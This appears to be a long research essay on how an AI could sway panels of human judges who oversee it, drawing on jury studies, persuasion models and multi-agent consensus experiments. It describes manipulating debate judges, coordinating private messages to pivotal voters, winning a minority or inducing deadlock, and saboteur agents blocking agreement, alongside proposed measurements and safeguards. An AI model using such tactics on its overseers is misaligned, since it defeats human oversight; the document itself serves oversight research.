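An AI that learned from judges' decisions might choose its own tactics by repeating whatever had won before. The experiment did not test this, since the researchers told the debaters which tactics to use. They also rewrote one side's text without changing the opponent's, so the opponent never responded to the manipulated argument. A live opponent might have exposed the manipulation and reduced the pull toward the manipulated side.

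### From one judge to a panel of five

The participants judged alone, and nobody has repeated the experiment with panels. A hypothetical calculation gives some idea of what the pull could do to one. Suppose each of five judges would normally be right 60 per cent of the time, and manipulation of the false side lowers this by 8.6 points, to 51.4 per cent. If the judges err independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

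p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

This falls from about 68 to 53 per cent. The panel loses almost 16 points, nearly twice as much as each judge.

In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) compared individuals and groups in theory and found that majority rule tends to enlarge a bias in close cases and shrink it in one-sided ones. Suppose a bias makes each of five independent jurors ten points more likely to vote guilty. If each juror's probability rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the chance of a guilty majority rises from 41 to 59 per cent. If it rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the chance of a guilty majority rises by less than three points. The detective debates were very close cases, since people who read the unmanipulated versions were right only about half the time.

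Kerr and colleagues discuss a mock-jury experiment that Kaplan and Miller published in 1978, which also manipulated both sides. The evidence against the defendant was either strong or weak, and at each strength either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor was obnoxious. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when the defence lawyer was the obnoxious one. After they talked for ten minutes in groups of 12, the difference was no longer significant.

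Kaplan argued that discussion had focused the jurors on the evidence. Kerr and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The evidence was either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned the same way, and moving toward the majority would have hidden the bias even if no one thought more carefully. If they are right, a panel that resists manipulation in a clear case could still be manipulated in a close one.

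### Five people who read the same debate

The calculation for five judges assumes that their errors are independent. When judges read the same debate, their errors aren't independent, even if they never speak to one another. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of a defendant you know is guilty. If you learned that the first ten jurors had voted not guilty, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably get it wrong too. If the jurors were independent, the first ten votes wouldn't help you predict the eleventh.

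In a model where jurors are independent only once the evidence is fixed, adding jurors makes the group better at interpreting that evidence but cannot correct misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its accuracy can only approach the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The judges on a debate panel share the same evidence, the arguments. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time in half of the debates and 40 per cent of the time in the other half. Average accuracy is still 60 per cent. The table compares this mixture with five independent judges, on the assumption that manipulation lowers every judge's accuracy by 8.6 points.

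| | Each judge | Majority of five | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no manipulation | 60% | 68% | near 100% |
| Independent errors, false side manipulated | 51.4% | 53% | near 100% |
| Mixed debates, no manipulation | 60% | 63% | near 50% |
| Mixed debates, false side manipulated | 51.4% | 52% | near 50% |

A large enough panel would overcome the manipulation completely if the judges' errors were independent, because each judge is still right slightly more than half the time. If the judges share debates, however, a panel that large would get every misleading debate wrong, with or without manipulation. The manipulation then lowers the five-judge panel's accuracy by about 11 points instead of 16, but only because the panel starts out less accurate.

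In this example, a very large panel is also less accurate than a single judge, but this is not true in general. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that, under assumptions they consider defensible, large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

Accuracy in the detective study ranged from 72 per cent for the missing quarterback to 29 per cent for the missing briefcase, among people who explained their verdicts. A large panel would almost certainly have got the briefcase story wrong. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest that speaking order had some influence, since judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. But each story was run in only one order, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speaking order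 from the difficulty of the stories.

The study could still provide some direct evidence about panels. The researchers planned for five people to judge each manipulated debate, and they released the responses. Someone could group the responses by debate and count how often the majority chose the manipulated side. The estimate would be rough because there were only 64 manipulated debates, but it would not require assuming that the judges' votes were independent.

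### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants rated how noticeable any biased debating was. Among those who read a manipulated debate, 55 per cent reported noticing some bias, compared with 49 per cent of those who read an unmanipulated one.

*Can we trust the judge?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes studying debate judges with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to detect something from a general readiness to report it. The usual measure of that ability is

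d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Someone who detected 84 per cent of manipulated debates and wrongly suspected 16 per cent of the others would score about 2. The detective judges score about 0.17, where zero would mean they could not tell the two apart at all.

Only 30 per cent of people who read a manipulated debate named the side that used manipulation, and 11 per cent also named the kind of manipulation. The paper does not report how many named the wrong side, so even the 30 per cent may be no better than guessing.

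The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to have voted for it than everyone else (48 per cent compared with 63 per cent, p = 0.014). Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they were asked about it after giving their verdict, and people who had just rejected a side had an obvious reason to call it the biased one. The 88 were no better than the others at finding the culprit, which makes sense because resisting manipulation improves accuracy when the manipulation supports the false side and lowers accuracy when it supports the true one.

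Judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 19 per cent higher odds of having chosen the manipulated side (p = 0.048), and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. If that pattern held on a panel, weighting votes by confidence would give the manipulated side a further advantage. Familiarity with the kind of bias made no difference to how often judges followed it.

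The judges' written explanations were more useful for predicting accuracy than for detecting influence. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, though nearly all of them had judged the two easier stories. The other judges who gave reasons were right 46 per cent of the time. When one side had used manipulation, the judges who relied on physical evidence still chose that side 69 per cent of the time. One judge called the manipulated side's argument more persuasive but did not mention that it was unusually wordy.

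Self-reports failed in other settings too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI steered people toward sponsored products. They detected this with 17.9 per cent accuracy, which fell to 9.5 per cent when the AI was instructed to hide its intent. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), one kind of warning made people comply less with a manipulative AI, but they did not flag more manipulation or report being more aware of it. A questionnaire would have missed both the AI's influence in the first experiment and the warning's protective effect in the second.

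Judges' reports therefore cannot replace measuring how their verdicts moved. They may still help researchers find arguments worth examining, provided that some judges answer the same questions about unmanipulated debates to show how often judges raise false alarms.

Judges who meet the same AI repeatedly may reveal more through their later votes. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude less often after it had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right one. The rate fell from 72.6 per cent of questions to 60.5 per cent. The detective judges saw only one debate each, so they had no chance to learn which debater to distrust.

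## When the AI wins only a few judges

The calculation for the detective debates assumed that the AI influenced all the judges equally, making each a little less accurate. An AI could also win over one or two judges completely and leave the rest of the panel alone. The minority-capture rate measures how often that is enough.

Let W be the number of judges the AI won over, meaning those who vote for its answer *a* but would have voted differently without the AI. A minority capture occurs when a panel of n judges chooses *a* but would have decided differently without the AI, and W is at least one but less than n/2.

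### One convert among five

Suppose five judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently. Their majority is wrong 32 per cent of the time. If an AI fixes one judge on the wrong answer, the majority is right only when at least three of the other four are right, which has probability

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.475

The panel is now wrong 52 per cent of the time. The table gives the results under three decision rules, rounded to whole percentages.

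| Judges fixed on the wrong answer | Majority: right / wrong | Four of five: right / wrong / no decision | Unanimity: right / wrong / no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 / 32 | 34 / 9 / 58 | 8 / 1 / 91 |
| 1 | 48 / 52 | 13 / 18 / 69 | 0 / 3 / 97 |
| 2 | 22 / 78 | 0 / 35 / 65 | 0 / 6 / 94 |

When the AI converts one judge under majority rule, the minority-capture rate is 21 per cent, not 52. That judge would have been wrong 40 per cent of the time without the AI. In the other 60 per cent of cases, losing the judge changes the decision only if the other four split two to two, which happens 35 per cent of the time. The rate is therefore 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21.

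Adding judges to the panel reduces the effect slowly. With nine judges of the same quality, one convert raises the error rate by 14 points instead of 21. The effect is also smaller when judges tend to err on the same debates, because the remaining judges then split evenly less often. If all five judges are 80 per cent accurate on half of the debates and 40 per cent accurate on the rest, one convert adds 13 points.

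If decisions must be unanimous, one judge won over by the AI can block every correct decision. This makes little difference in the table, because judges this weak rarely all agree. But five judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on the right answer in 59 per cent of cases, and a single convert would reduce that to zero. Under majority rule, the same convert would raise the panel's error rate only from 1 to 5 per cent.

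If a failed vote means rejection, a unanimity rule protects a panel well against an AI pushing for approval but poorly against one pushing for rejection.

### A different majority each time

Economists have studied which voters a persuader should target. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) models a politician who wants a group to approve a proposal. The politician chooses what a test of the proposal will reveal, but everyone sees the result and the politician can't lie about it.

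The main example has three voters and three equally likely states of the world. The proposal gives one voter a gain of 1.1 and the other two a loss of 1 each, and the state determines who gains. With no test, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If a test revealed the exact state, the two losers would vote no.

The politician instead uses a test that rules out one of the two false states at random. Suppose it rules out the state in which voter C gains. Voters A and B then each have an even chance of being the winner, so each expects to gain 0.05 and votes yes. Two voters approve whichever state the test rules out, so the proposal always passes, and every voter loses 0.3 on average.

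Each voter in this example votes yes two thirds of the time, so none always sides with the politician. Looking for judges who always favour the AI would miss this strategy.

The strategy fails under unanimity. The three payoffs add up to −0.9 in every state, so no test result can make all three voters expect a gain. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that under unanimity the politician's test never leaves a voter worse off on average. Under simple majority, the test never makes a majority better off and may make a majority worse off. If the voters rank the states in the same order and would agree if they knew the truth, none of them would prefer another rule to unanimity.

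This doesn't contradict the table above, where unanimity was the easiest rule to block, because the politician wants approval and gains nothing from blocking.

### Telling judges different things

An AI that chats with judges separately can also give each one a different message. In *Discriminatory Persuasion*, Chan, Li and Wang (2015) study voters who all want to approve good proposals and reject bad ones but differ in how much they mind approving a bad one. A voter with a "threshold of doubt" of 3 approves only if the proposal is at least three times as likely to be good as bad.

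In one example, three judges with thresholds of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 decide by majority on an item that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the AI has to tell everyone the same thing, its best strategy is to target judge 2 by recommending every good item and a third of the bad ones. This gives judge 2 just enough reason to follow the recommendation. Judge 1 gets more reassurance than necessary, and judge 3 always votes no.

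Private messages let the AI use that surplus. Chan and colleagues' formula gives the following best strategy for these three judges.

| Judges told to approve | If the item is good | If the item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| 1 and 3 | 0% | 8.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 37.5% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 58.3% |

Judge 1 hears "approve" for 62.5 per cent of good items and 41.7 per cent of bad ones, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 3 for judge 2 and 4.5 for judge 3, so each judge has exactly enough reason to comply. The panel now approves 41.7 per cent of bad items instead of 33.3 per cent.

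The advantage disappears if the judges compare messages. Judges 1 and 3 would realise that the item was bad, because the AI never recommends a good item to that pair alone. If judges 1 and 2 both heard "approve", judge 2 would calculate odds of only 1.9 to 1 and vote no. Private messages also add nothing if the vote must be unanimous, because only one combination of messages can then win. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies cases where only some of the private messages leak.

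In larger groups, the persuader works on more voters than it needs for a majority. It starts with those easiest to convince and may ignore the hardest.

In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) consider a project that needs the approval of every member of a group, where each member cares about a different but related aspect. If each member sees evidence only about their own aspect, the persuader gives the most accurate evidence to the most demanding members and may even tell them the whole truth. The most lenient members approve without evidence of their own, because their votes matter only if the demanding members have also approved.

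Bardhi and Guo compare this with earlier work by Caillaud and Tirole, in which a persuader informs a moderate member so that a more pessimistic one will go along. An AI might likewise focus on persuading one judge whom the others trust. It would then have convinced only that judge directly, even if the vote was unanimous.

### Assumptions behind the theory

These models assume that the persuader commits to a strategy in advance, that voters know the strategy, and that they draw correct conclusions from what they hear. Most people who judge AI work could not describe the AI's strategy, and they may trust it more or less than they should. Alonso and Câmara also leave out deliberation and any information that voters gather for themselves.

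The messages must also be correlated. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds that private messages never help the persuader and may hurt. Chan and colleagues explain that their result differs because Wang's persuader sends each voter an independent message, while theirs coordinates the messages. To coordinate its messages, an AI would have to share information across its chats or follow a common plan in all of them.

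The most extreme results depend on strategic voting, in which voters consider only the cases where their vote would decide the outcome. Suppose an AI almost always recommends approval to more judges than it needs for a majority, whatever the item's quality. Very rarely, it sends convincing messages to just enough judges. A strategic judge reasons that their vote matters only in those rare cases, when the recommendation is trustworthy, so they always follow it.

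Chan and colleagues rule out this kind of strategy by requiring that a larger number of recommendations to approve is never weaker evidence of quality than a smaller number. They show that without this restriction, persuaders can make approval as close to certain as they like. *Persuading Strategic Voters* similarly describes an optimal strategy in which no vote is decisive.

This power is weaker in a later model, where voters suffer a personal penalty for voting for the proposal. In *Pivotal Persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2018) find that private messages still help, but can guarantee approval only if at least one voter, deciding alone, would have approved without being persuaded.

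Real judges may simply vote for what they think is right, so the models are more useful for showing where a panel is vulnerable than for predicting how often an AI would succeed. They also suggest that letting judges read one another's conversations with the AI before voting would be an easy safeguard for panels that decide by majority.

### Two people who called blue slides green

The persuader in these models acts on the judges, but the judges never try to persuade one another. Social psychologists have studied how members of a group influence each other. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six people and asked them to name the colour aloud. Two members of each group were secretly working with the researchers and called every slide green.

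The other four members said "green" in 8.42 per cent of their answers, and about a third of them did so at least once. When the confederates called only two thirds of the slides green, the figure fell to 1.25 per cent. People in groups without confederates almost never said "green". The minority therefore had some influence, but mainly when it was consistent.

The confederates would seldom have won a vote. A green majority needed four of the six people, so the two confederates had to win over two of the other four on the same slide. If those four had answered independently of one another, this would have happened on about 4 per cent of slides. The true figure may have been higher, because hearing one person give way could have made others more likely to do so.

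Moscovici later argued that people go along with a majority to avoid standing out and may privately disagree, while a consistent minority makes them think again, which can change their minds more slowly but for longer. In 1980, Moscovici and Bernard Personnaz reported that a minority had altered the colour of the afterimages people saw, but attempts to replicate that result had mixed success.

If the theory is right, a vote taken straight after discussion could miss some of a minority's influence. A private ballot some days later would help detect it.

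### AI agents as a majority and a minority

Lee and Lee (2026) tested these ideas with AI agents in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*. Each of 127 people privately rated a statement from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support), then read four rounds of messages from three GPT-4o agents and rated the statement again after each round. Everyone did this once with a factual question, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and once with a question of values, such as whether customers must always tip.

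The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three arrangements. In the first, all three agents opposed the person's view throughout. In the second, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In the third, one agent opposed it at first, a second joined the opposition in the third round, and the last joined in the fourth. The table gives the results for factual claims. The two averages cover all four rounds and come from the coefficients of the published statistical models.

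| Agents opposing the person | People | Average size of change, points | Average movement toward the opposing side, points | Switched sides at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 41 | 31 | 12 | 46% |
| One | 43 | 24 | 13 | 26% |
| One, growing to three | 43 | 18 | 3 | 37% |

Lee and Lee conclude that a unanimous majority caused the largest changes of opinion, which is true if movement in either direction counts. On average, a lone dissenter moved people toward its side about as far as three opponents did. The arrangements did not differ significantly in directional movement after correction, or in how many people switched sides (p = 0.14).

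Some people reacted to the united opposition by becoming surer of their original view. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, calls people "aligning" if their ratings stayed on the agents' side of their starting point and "reinforcing" if they stayed on the other side. On factual claims, 10 people were aligning and 7 were reinforcing with three opponents, compared with 14 and 6 with one opponent. A display of AI consensus might therefore divide a panel of judges as well as persuade some of them.

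The experiment had no group that rated the statements repeatedly without meeting any agents. People who start near one end of the scale have more room to move back than to move further out, so some of the 12 or 13 points might have appeared without any AI. The agents also opposed whatever the person believed, so people who started out wrong and moved toward the agents were correcting a mistake.

On questions of values, only 9 to 12 per cent of people switched sides. A lone AI dissenter may have more influence on a panel that checks facts than on one that judges whether an answer is tasteful or fair.

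Adding more AI agents doesn't always make them more persuasive. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 participants discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. According to NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), a summary from the researchers' university, the agents used the same arguments however many there were. Three agents that disagreed with a participant changed opinions more than one did, but five were less persuasive than three and pushed some people further from the agents' view. The share of participants who felt pressure to fit in rose from 3 per cent with one agent to 12 per cent with three and 20 per cent with five.

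In both experiments, each person faced the agents alone, so neither shows whether a judge won over by an AI could persuade other people.

### Finding the judges the AI won over

A judge who votes against *a* on the independent ballot and for *a* after meeting the AI might have changed their mind without meeting it. To estimate how many would have, researchers can randomly choose which judges meet the AI and give the others a neutral summary to read.

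Suppose 200 judges who start out against *a* meet the AI, and 50 of them switch. Another 200 such judges read the summary instead, and 20 switch. If the AI did not put off any judges who would otherwise have switched, it caused about 30 of the 50 switches in the first group, but as with captured panels, nobody can tell which ones. Each switch has a 60 per cent chance of having been caused by the AI, so a panel with two switchers might contain two judges the AI won over, one or none.

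A better design for measuring minority capture limits how many judges the AI can reach. On some panels of five, the AI would speak to two randomly chosen judges, and on control panels it would speak to none. If the panels with the AI choose *a* more often than the control panels, the AI must have gained those decisions by speaking to a minority. Researchers should count W on the private ballot before discussion, because the two judges may convince the other three during discussion, and a minority capture can then end in a 5 to 0 vote.

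This count will include some panels that worked as they should. Suppose the AI shows one judge a line in a document that contradicts the answer all five judges preferred. That judge shows it to the others, and they all change their votes. The AI changed the decision by winning over one judge, but the evidence would have convinced a careful panel whatever its source. Counting this as capture would penalise an AI for pointing out a mistake, and would make panels that ignore good evidence look safer.

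If the right answer is known, researchers can count only the panels that the AI led to a wrong decision. If it isn't known, they can give a new panel the evidence that convinced the judge, without the AI's wording or any mention of the AI. If the new panel reaches the same decision, the evidence was probably sufficient and the case should not count.

### Helping a dissenter on purpose

Some AI systems are meant to strengthen a minority. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied one in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions encouraged seniors to make safe choices and juniors to make bold ones, and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group chose a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other.

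Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus private channel |
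|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors felt less safe with the private channel, which was supposed to protect them. Several said the group had ignored their ideas when the AI presented them, and one senior admitted ignoring the AI because it was an AI. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact averages are uncertain.

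Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so that figure does not show whether the groups should have listened to the juniors more.

If the AI had helped a junior persuade the panel of a view the junior already held, the case would not count as minority capture under the definition above, because the AI would not have persuaded anyone before the discussion. Researchers would need the independent ballots to see this.

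They would also need the private messages. The seniors could not tell the junior's ideas from the AI's, and an AI with a preference could use the same channel to alter what the junior had written.

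## Deadlock in juries and in consensus games

An AI that wins over a judge or two may not get the decision it wants, but it may stop the panel from reaching one. To tell whether it has done so, researchers need to know how often panels deadlock without an AI involved. American criminal juries provide a long record. With few exceptions, all the jurors, usually 12, have to agree on a verdict. If they can't, the result is a hung jury, and the prosecution may try the case again before new jurors.

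### How often juries hang

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected judges' reports on 3,576 criminal jury trials for their book *The American Jury* (1966). The jury hung in 5.5 per cent of them. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) found a similar average of 6.2 per cent in 30 large urban courts between 1996 and 1998.

Individual courts were often far from that average. Reported rates ranged from 0.1 per cent in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8 per cent in Los Angeles County. Federal criminal juries hung in 2 to 3 per cent of trials, but those in Washington, D.C., hung in 9.5 per cent between 1994 and 1997.

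Some of the variation arises because courts disagree about whether to count a jury as hung when it agrees on one charge and deadlocks on another. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues therefore applied the same three definitions of a hung jury to trials in four courts. They also sent questionnaires to judges, lawyers and jurors there.

| Jury hung on | Los Angeles | Maricopa County (Phoenix) | Bronx | Washington, D.C. | All four |
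|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every charge | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 12.8% | 7.5% |
| The first charge, usually the most serious | 16.2% | 5.1% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| Any charge | 19.5% | 7.7% | 3.1% | 22.3% | 12.8% |

The courts' deadlock rates differ under every definition of deadlock, so differences in counting explain only part of the variation. A rate of 12 per cent would be ordinary in Los Angeles but alarming in the Bronx. Researchers studying an AI's influence therefore can't use a published average in place of a control group of panels.

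Retrials give some idea of what a second panel would do with the same case. In nine counties that kept records, about a third of 453 hung cases went to a new jury, and only 8 per cent of those juries hung again. This suggests deadlock depends on the particular jurors as well as the case. But prosecutors choose which cases to retry and can present them differently the second time, so the rate might be higher if all hung cases were retried.

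### What hung juries have in common

Juries hang more often when the evidence is close. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, they hung in 10 per cent of cases where the judge thought guilt was a close question. When the evidence clearly favoured one side, the rate was 2 per cent if it was easy to follow and 5 per cent if it was complex, according to *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues.

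The later study found the same pattern in the jurors' ratings. No jury hung in the cases that jurors rated clearest, while 24 per cent hung on at least one charge in the most ambiguous ones. However, the jurors gave these ratings after the trial, and failing to agree may have made the evidence seem more ambiguous. Judges rated the evidence before they knew the outcome, and their ratings did not differ significantly between hung juries and the rest. The judges could still partly predict deadlock. On average, they estimated a 38 per cent chance of deadlock for juries that later hung, compared with 19 per cent for juries that reached verdicts.

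If close evidence does cause deadlocks, an AI could deadlock a panel by making a clear item look doubtful, without convincing anyone of the answer it favours. The panel's average rating might not reveal this. On average, jurors on hung juries rated the prosecution's case about as strong as other jurors did, but their ratings varied more within each jury, with a standard deviation of 1.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.22 on juries that reached verdicts.

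The first ballot is also informative. This table combines the published counts for juries that reached verdicts and juries that hung.

| Share of jurors on the larger side at the first ballot | Juries | Hung | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–63% | 54 | 8 | 15% |
| 64–82% | 99 | 16 | 16% |
| 83% or more | 174 | 5 | 3% |

For a jury of 12, the last row means that at most two jurors disagreed with the rest. Such juries seldom hung. Kalven and Zeisel had found something similar in a much smaller sample, and concluded that one or two jurors rarely hold out to the end unless others sided with them at the beginning. The earlier calculation, in which one judge won over by an AI could block every correct unanimous decision, assumed that this judge would never give in. The jury data suggest that a judge with no allies on the panel often would give in.

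Distrust among jurors is harder to assess because the questionnaires had no direct question about it. They included a question about whether there were unreasonable people on the jury, and the average answer was 4.6 out of 7 on hung juries and 2.6 on the others. Jurors on hung juries also reported more conflict and less open-mindedness. Again, jurors answered after the trial, and people who have just failed to persuade someone are likely to find that person unreasonable.

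Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also examined each of the 46 hung juries for causes. They named weak evidence as the main cause in 27 cases. Poor relations during deliberation contributed in 13 cases but were never the main cause. The researchers were exploring possible causes and did not have several people classify the cases independently. Still, their review gives little support to the idea that quarrels alone hang juries. Jurors' general trust in the police or the courts did not predict deadlock either.

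### Unanimous verdicts that hide a split

A jury can reach a verdict and remain divided. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans used the same questionnaires to compare each jury's verdict with what its members said they would have decided alone. Between 38 and 54 per cent of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently, depending on how they treated cases with several charges.

By the measure that gave the lower figure, 351 jurors disagreed with their jury's majority. Of these, 82 held out and hung the jury, and the other 269 went along with the verdict. Jurors who preferred acquittal held out 35 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for jurors who preferred conviction.

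Some jurors may have misunderstood the question and reported what they thought before deliberating rather than after. Even so, a low deadlock rate is weak evidence that a panel's members agree. An AI could divide a panel without raising the rate if the outnumbered judges gave way.

### AI agents that had to agree on a number

Juries deadlock because jurors disagree about something, but Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that groups of AI agents can deadlock even when no agent has any reason to prefer one outcome to another. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers.

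In each round, every agent proposed a number and gave a reason, which all the others could read. The agents then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of them voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Berdoz and colleagues distinguished three outcomes:

- valid agreement, where the game stopped with all the honest agents holding the same number, and one of them had started with it
- invalid agreement, where the game stopped without meeting that condition
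- no agreement, where the 50 rounds ran out

Valid agreement corresponds to a panel that works as it should, and no agreement corresponds to deadlock. Invalid agreement is the closest outcome to capture, but it also includes games that stopped while the honest agents still held different numbers, which is not capture. Capture could also count as valid agreement, if a saboteur talked the group into a number the saboteur wanted and an honest agent happened to start with that number.

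Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without a saboteur ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4 per cent with Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent with Qwen3-8B, the two models tested. Groups of 16 agreed less often than groups of four. Both models are small, and stronger ones might do much better.

Warning groups of Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present made agreement harder, even when there were none. The groups reached valid agreement in 59.1 per cent of runs with the warning and 75.4 per cent without it, and took about half as long without it. People may react differently, but an experiment that warns human judges about manipulation should give control panels the same warning.

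Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. Valid agreement became less common, and most failures were timeouts. Invalid agreement remained rare.

The researchers told the saboteurs to prevent agreement, and a saboteur won if time ran out. None of them had a number to promote. The experiment shows that agents told to cause deadlock can cause it, but it did not test what they would do if told to steer the group. It therefore does not establish that an AI can divide a group more easily than it can capture one. There were also only 25 runs for each number of saboteurs, and an outcome that never occurs in 25 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 13 per cent.

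### Votes that saboteurs could withhold

The rule for stopping the game also helped the saboteurs. It required two thirds of all the agents, including the saboteurs, to vote to stop, and the saboteurs had been told that voting to continue was usually best. The last column below shows how many of the eight honest agents had to vote to stop if no saboteur did.

| Saboteurs | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes needed |
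|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 8 |

With three or four saboteurs, a single honest agent that voted for another round could keep the game going, so the honest agents might all have settled on the same number and still timed out. Some of the deadlocks may therefore reflect the saboteurs' votes rather than any influence on the other agents.

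*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later experiment without the stopping vote. Anand and Pappas had 15 honest agents exchange numbers for a fixed number of rounds, then checked whether they all held the same one. Some saboteurs pushed toward high numbers and others toward low ones to divide the honest agents. Agreement still became less common as the number of saboteurs grew, so saboteurs can divide a group through their proposals alone.

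Anand and Pappas also tested a defence from classical work on unreliable computer networks. If there are B saboteurs, each honest agent ignores the B highest and B lowest numbers before making its next proposal. In theory, a group of at least 3B + 1 members can always reach agreement by some method, but agents without this defence often failed in groups well above that size. With it, they agreed in nearly every run, even when there were too many saboteurs for the theory to guarantee agreement.

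The filter worked so well partly because the saboteurs proposed the extreme numbers it removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could propose numbers within the honest agents' range. Such a saboteur might also be able to steer the group, and the experiment would not have detected this because it counted any number shared by all the honest agents as a success.

Using the filter on human judges would have another drawback. If five judges rate a piece of work 20, 60, 70, 75 and 80, ignoring the highest and lowest ratings discards the rating of the only judge who thinks the work is bad. An AI may have misled that judge, or that judge may be the only one who noticed a serious mistake.

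### Time limits, decision rules and abstentions

A deadlock rate depends on how long the panel has to deliberate. Of 57 juries that told the judge they were having trouble, in trials where the records show how the judge responded, 24 went on to reach verdicts on every charge. Many of those might have hung under a strict time limit. For this reason, Hans and colleagues warn against estimating deadlock rates from mock juries, which often have to stop before they have a full chance to agree. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison, so they may give way more easily than real ones.

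Giving a group more time does not always help it agree. In the experiment by Anand and Pappas, groups with six saboteurs and no filter never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Without saboteurs, agreement rose from 70 to 90 per cent as the round limit increased, though with only ten runs at each limit this could be chance. If the pattern is real, a longer limit could help distinguish panels that are slow to agree from panels that something is preventing from agreeing.

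Relaxing the decision rule should also reduce deadlock. In both Kalven and Zeisel's sample and the later one, 42 per cent of hung juries had no more than two jurors in the minority at the final vote. Accepting 10-to-2 verdicts would have resolved those cases if the jurors had still behaved the same way. They might not have, because juries that don't need unanimity tend to stop talking once they have enough votes.

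There is little direct evidence from real trials. Kalven and Zeisel reported that 3.1 per cent of juries hung in the two states that allowed majority verdicts, compared with 5.6 per cent elsewhere. Supreme Court justices cited these figures when the Court upheld majority verdicts in 1972. But those two states contributed only 64 trials, so the 3.1 per cent was two hung juries.

Abstentions can create or remove a deadlock. Suppose a panel of five would vote 3 to 2 under majority rule. If an AI persuades one judge in the majority to abstain, the vote is tied. If the rule instead requires unanimity among those who vote, a panel split 4 to 1 is deadlocked, and the AI can produce a decision by persuading the dissenter to abstain.

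The effect also depends on whether the rule counts everyone or only those who vote. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, only saboteurs could abstain. Since the threshold was two thirds of all agents, abstaining had the same effect as voting to continue. If the threshold had been two thirds of the votes cast, four abstaining saboteurs would have reduced the number of honest votes needed from eight to six. Researchers should therefore set the rule on abstentions in advance and report how many judges abstain.

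### How long the panel took and where it stopped

A count of deadlocks doesn't distinguish a panel that decides in five minutes from one that decides just before time runs out. It would therefore miss most of the delay if an AI made every panel take longer but pushed only a few past the limit.

An AI's effect on the deadlock rate depends on the time limit. Suppose an undecided panel has the same chance of deciding each minute. If 6 per cent of control panels are still undecided after an hour, half of all control panels will have decided within about 15 minutes. If an AI slows its panels so that 12 per cent are undecided after an hour, half will have decided within about 20 minutes.

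| Time limit | Deadlock rate without the AI | Deadlock rate with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24% | 35% |
| 60 minutes | 6% | 12% |
| 120 minutes | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The AI has the same effect on the panels in every row. With a two-hour limit, however, deadlocks are so rare that a researcher who counted only deadlocks would probably miss the effect. Measuring decision times would reveal it under any of the three limits.

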